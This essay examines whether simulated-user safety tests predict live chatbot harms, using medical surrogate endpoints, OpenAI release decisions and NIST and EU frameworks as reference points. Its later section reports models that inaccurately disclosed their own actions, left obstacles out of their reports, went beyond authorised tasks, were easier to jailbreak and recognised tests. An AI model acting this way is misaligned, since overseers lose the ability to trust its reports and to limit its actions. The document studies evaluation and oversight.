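The least realistic assumption is that the developer knows a large change is coming. Without it, the relevant measure is how often a predicted rise was followed by a large one. A large rise in the rate, by a factor of at least 1.5, occurred in eight of the study's 27 comparisons (30%). Deployment simulation predicted a rise in 11 comparisons, and a large rise followed in seven of them (64%). Challenging Prompts predicted a rise in 14, and a large rise followed in five (36%), which is hardly better than the 30% a developer could have assumed without running the test.

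None of these figures applies to tests with simulated users, but a developer that records its simulator's predictions could calculate equivalent ones.

### When medicine lets a proxy replace the outcome

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial would take years to show whether a treatment prevents deaths. They often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

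The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning that improving a predictor of an outcome may not improve the outcome itself. Patients who have certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these heartbeats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

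In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed accepting a surrogate only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. This means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. Few surrogates can meet this strict condition. A later approach compares many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most.

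For a chatbot, the update is the treatment, the simulator score is the surrogate and the rate of harm in use is the outcome. Changes in the score from one update to the next have to track changes in harm; it isn't enough for bad conversations in the simulator to resemble bad ones in real life. For emotional reliance, the two moved in opposite directions with GPT-5.4, which failed less often than GPT-5.2 with simulated users but more often in production. One such case doesn't show whether the surrogate is good in general. To judge that, a developer would need results from dozens of updates, all scored by the same grader.

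The US Food and Drug Administration can grant ordinary approval based on an established surrogate, such as lower blood pressure. For serious conditions, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company generally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the agency can withdraw approval if the company doesn't.

A simulated adversarial score is at best a less established surrogate for everyday failures. By the same logic, a developer could release a model based on such scores if it committed to checking them against the model's behaviour in use and could withdraw the model quickly. A company that hosts its own chatbot can withdraw it, but one that publishes the model's weights can't, so it needs better evidence before release.

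The comparison doesn't extend to misuse, because a surrogate endpoint predicts an average over patients, while an attacker needs only one approach that works.

### A simulated regression with no live increase

In March and August 2026, OpenAI released models that had done worse on self-harm in tests with simulated users, after it saw no increase in bad responses in live experiments. There are reasonable arguments for and against such a decision.

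The argument for release is that a developer should care most about what happens to its actual users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says, for example, that it matters little if a jailbreak can produce hateful content, provided such content is rare in practice. He also recalled no complaints about how GPT-5.5 handled mental health, although its simulated score had dropped sharply. He objects to the measure itself, because a model can avoid breaking a safety policy by being too cautious to help. A person in danger may need a frank conversation more than a compliant response.

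The objection about caution is a good one, and a developer can answer it only by having clinicians read the failed transcripts. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence, for the reasons given above. The argument from ordinary traffic is stronger for hateful remarks than for suicide, where a few failures could outweigh thousands of minor ones. Mowshowitz himself welcomes tests with simulated users because the terrible outcomes he knows of followed long conversations, the kind these tests simulate.

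How reassuring a live result is depends on which kinds of increase the experiment could have detected. Suppose a regression in simulated tests leaves three possibilities, with the probabilities in the middle column below, which are invented for this example. The developer then grades 157,000 live responses from each model, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold rise, and finds no significant increase.

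| Effect on live self-harm failures, per 100,000 responses | Chance before the experiment | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 60% |
| A rise in a few difficult conversations (5 to 5.33) | 30% | 35% |
| A general rise (5 to 15) | 20% | 5% |

The experiment makes a general rise unlikely, but it provides almost no evidence about a rise only among the few users in severe distress, which is what the simulator was built to find. A rise limited to those users even becomes slightly more probable, because the alternative of a general rise is now less likely.

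The developer should also consider the harm caused by delaying the release. With these probabilities, releasing the model would cause a little over 4,000 additional bad self-harm responses a week on average. Suppose the same update would prevent two mental-health failures per 100,000 responses, or 14,000 a week. If every failure counted equally, the developer should release it. If a bad self-harm response is more than about three times as harmful as one of the failures the update prevents, the developer should wait. Many people would judge encouraging suicide to be far more than three times as harmful as clumsy reassurance.

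The developer also has options besides releasing the new model or waiting. It makes sense to repeat the simulated test with a much larger sample before testing on live users, because further simulated conversations cost money but expose nobody to harm. If the regression persists and the transcripts are in fact harmful, the developer could release the new model but send conversations about self-harm to the older one. This would keep most of the benefit of the update, though the detector that redirects conversations would miss some.

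A live experiment that finds no increase in failures is not a good reason to set aside a confirmed regression on self-harm in simulated tests, unless the developer can show that the experiment had enough responses from people at risk. For a milder failure, such as swearing or crude jokes, the developer should usually go by the live result, because the average rate is what matters and waiting for more evidence would do more harm than the failure itself.

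### What OpenAI has done

The clearest case of a developer acting on test results alone is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

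The model had become less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it is also more likely to take actions that nobody authorised. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure that it didn't act unsafely or without authorisation.

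Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. It also released a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Early tests had found that both were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests in response. When reporting on their work, both were also more likely to leave out obstacles they had met. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating why.

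Poor reporting to the user was therefore one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not stop the release of GPT-6.2. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the problem may have been milder in the newer model, which also performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Jain hasn't said publicly how much poor reporting OpenAI will accept, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI became more tolerant. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which further complicates the comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* argues that tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so a new model with the same scores as its predecessor may well be less safe.

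A shelved model produces no field data to compare with its test scores. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody can check whether it would have misbehaved with real users as its test results suggested. Researchers who compare driving-test scores with accident records have the same problem, because candidates who fail don't get a licence and have no records. If a developer blocks every model that does very badly in its tests, the released models will all have fairly similar scores, and the scores may seem to predict little. The correlation among released models can therefore be weak even if the test has prevented serious harm. Replaying old conversations with a shelved model would at least show whether another method gives similar results, without exposing users to the model.

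Published forecasts make a developer's judgement easier to examine. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, which it checked against production, are the best example so far. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also forecasts misaligned behaviour by replaying employees' coding sessions. A forecast would help more if the developer also stated, before seeing the results, what rate would delay the release and what live result would reverse it.

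### NIST's ARIA programme and the EU Code of Practice

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines the main kinds of evidence in one evaluation. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming stresses it, and field testing looks at how people engage with it in regular use. ARIA aims partly to close gaps that make it hard to generalise from evaluations to the real world, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024).

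*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a 2025 report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, presents the results of a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot's three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The researchers annotated the dialogues and gave the testers questionnaires, so the results include both the graders' labels and the testers' opinions of the conversations.

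NIST's pilot put the same applications through all three levels, which is a good way to find where the levels disagree. But seven applications are too few to show whether red-teaming results predict field results, and none of the scenarios comes close to a suicidal crisis. People who fill in questionnaires for a test may also behave differently from ordinary users. NIST combines the results in an index called CoRIx and says it is still working out how to include measurement uncertainty in the final figures. Until then, it will be hard to tell a real difference between two applications from noise. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for organisations planning similar evaluations.

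The European Union's rules go further by connecting the evidence to the decision to release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and the large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks. Companies that sign it commit to evaluating their models, estimating the risks, monitoring the models after release, and using the results to decide whether to go ahead.

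The Code calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results are a good enough proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can support this claim by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. This is a weaker standard than predictive validity, because a company could document those differences without comparing its scores with what happened after release. But post-market monitoring supplies the data for that comparison, so a company that follows the Code should be able to make it.

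Signatories also have to define measurable levels of risk in advance and say which levels they accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but that setting it beforehand stops them from adjusting it when a release is near. This would help when a simulated test shows a regression on self-harm, because a developer can easily find reasons to trust whichever measurement favours release. However, the Code specifically names only the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company might conclude that self-harm in private conversations falls outside these categories.

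The Code also requires independent external evaluations, with two exceptions. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark results are part of the evidence for similar safety, so if the benchmarks miss a way in which the new model is worse, the company could skip the external evaluation that might have found the problem.
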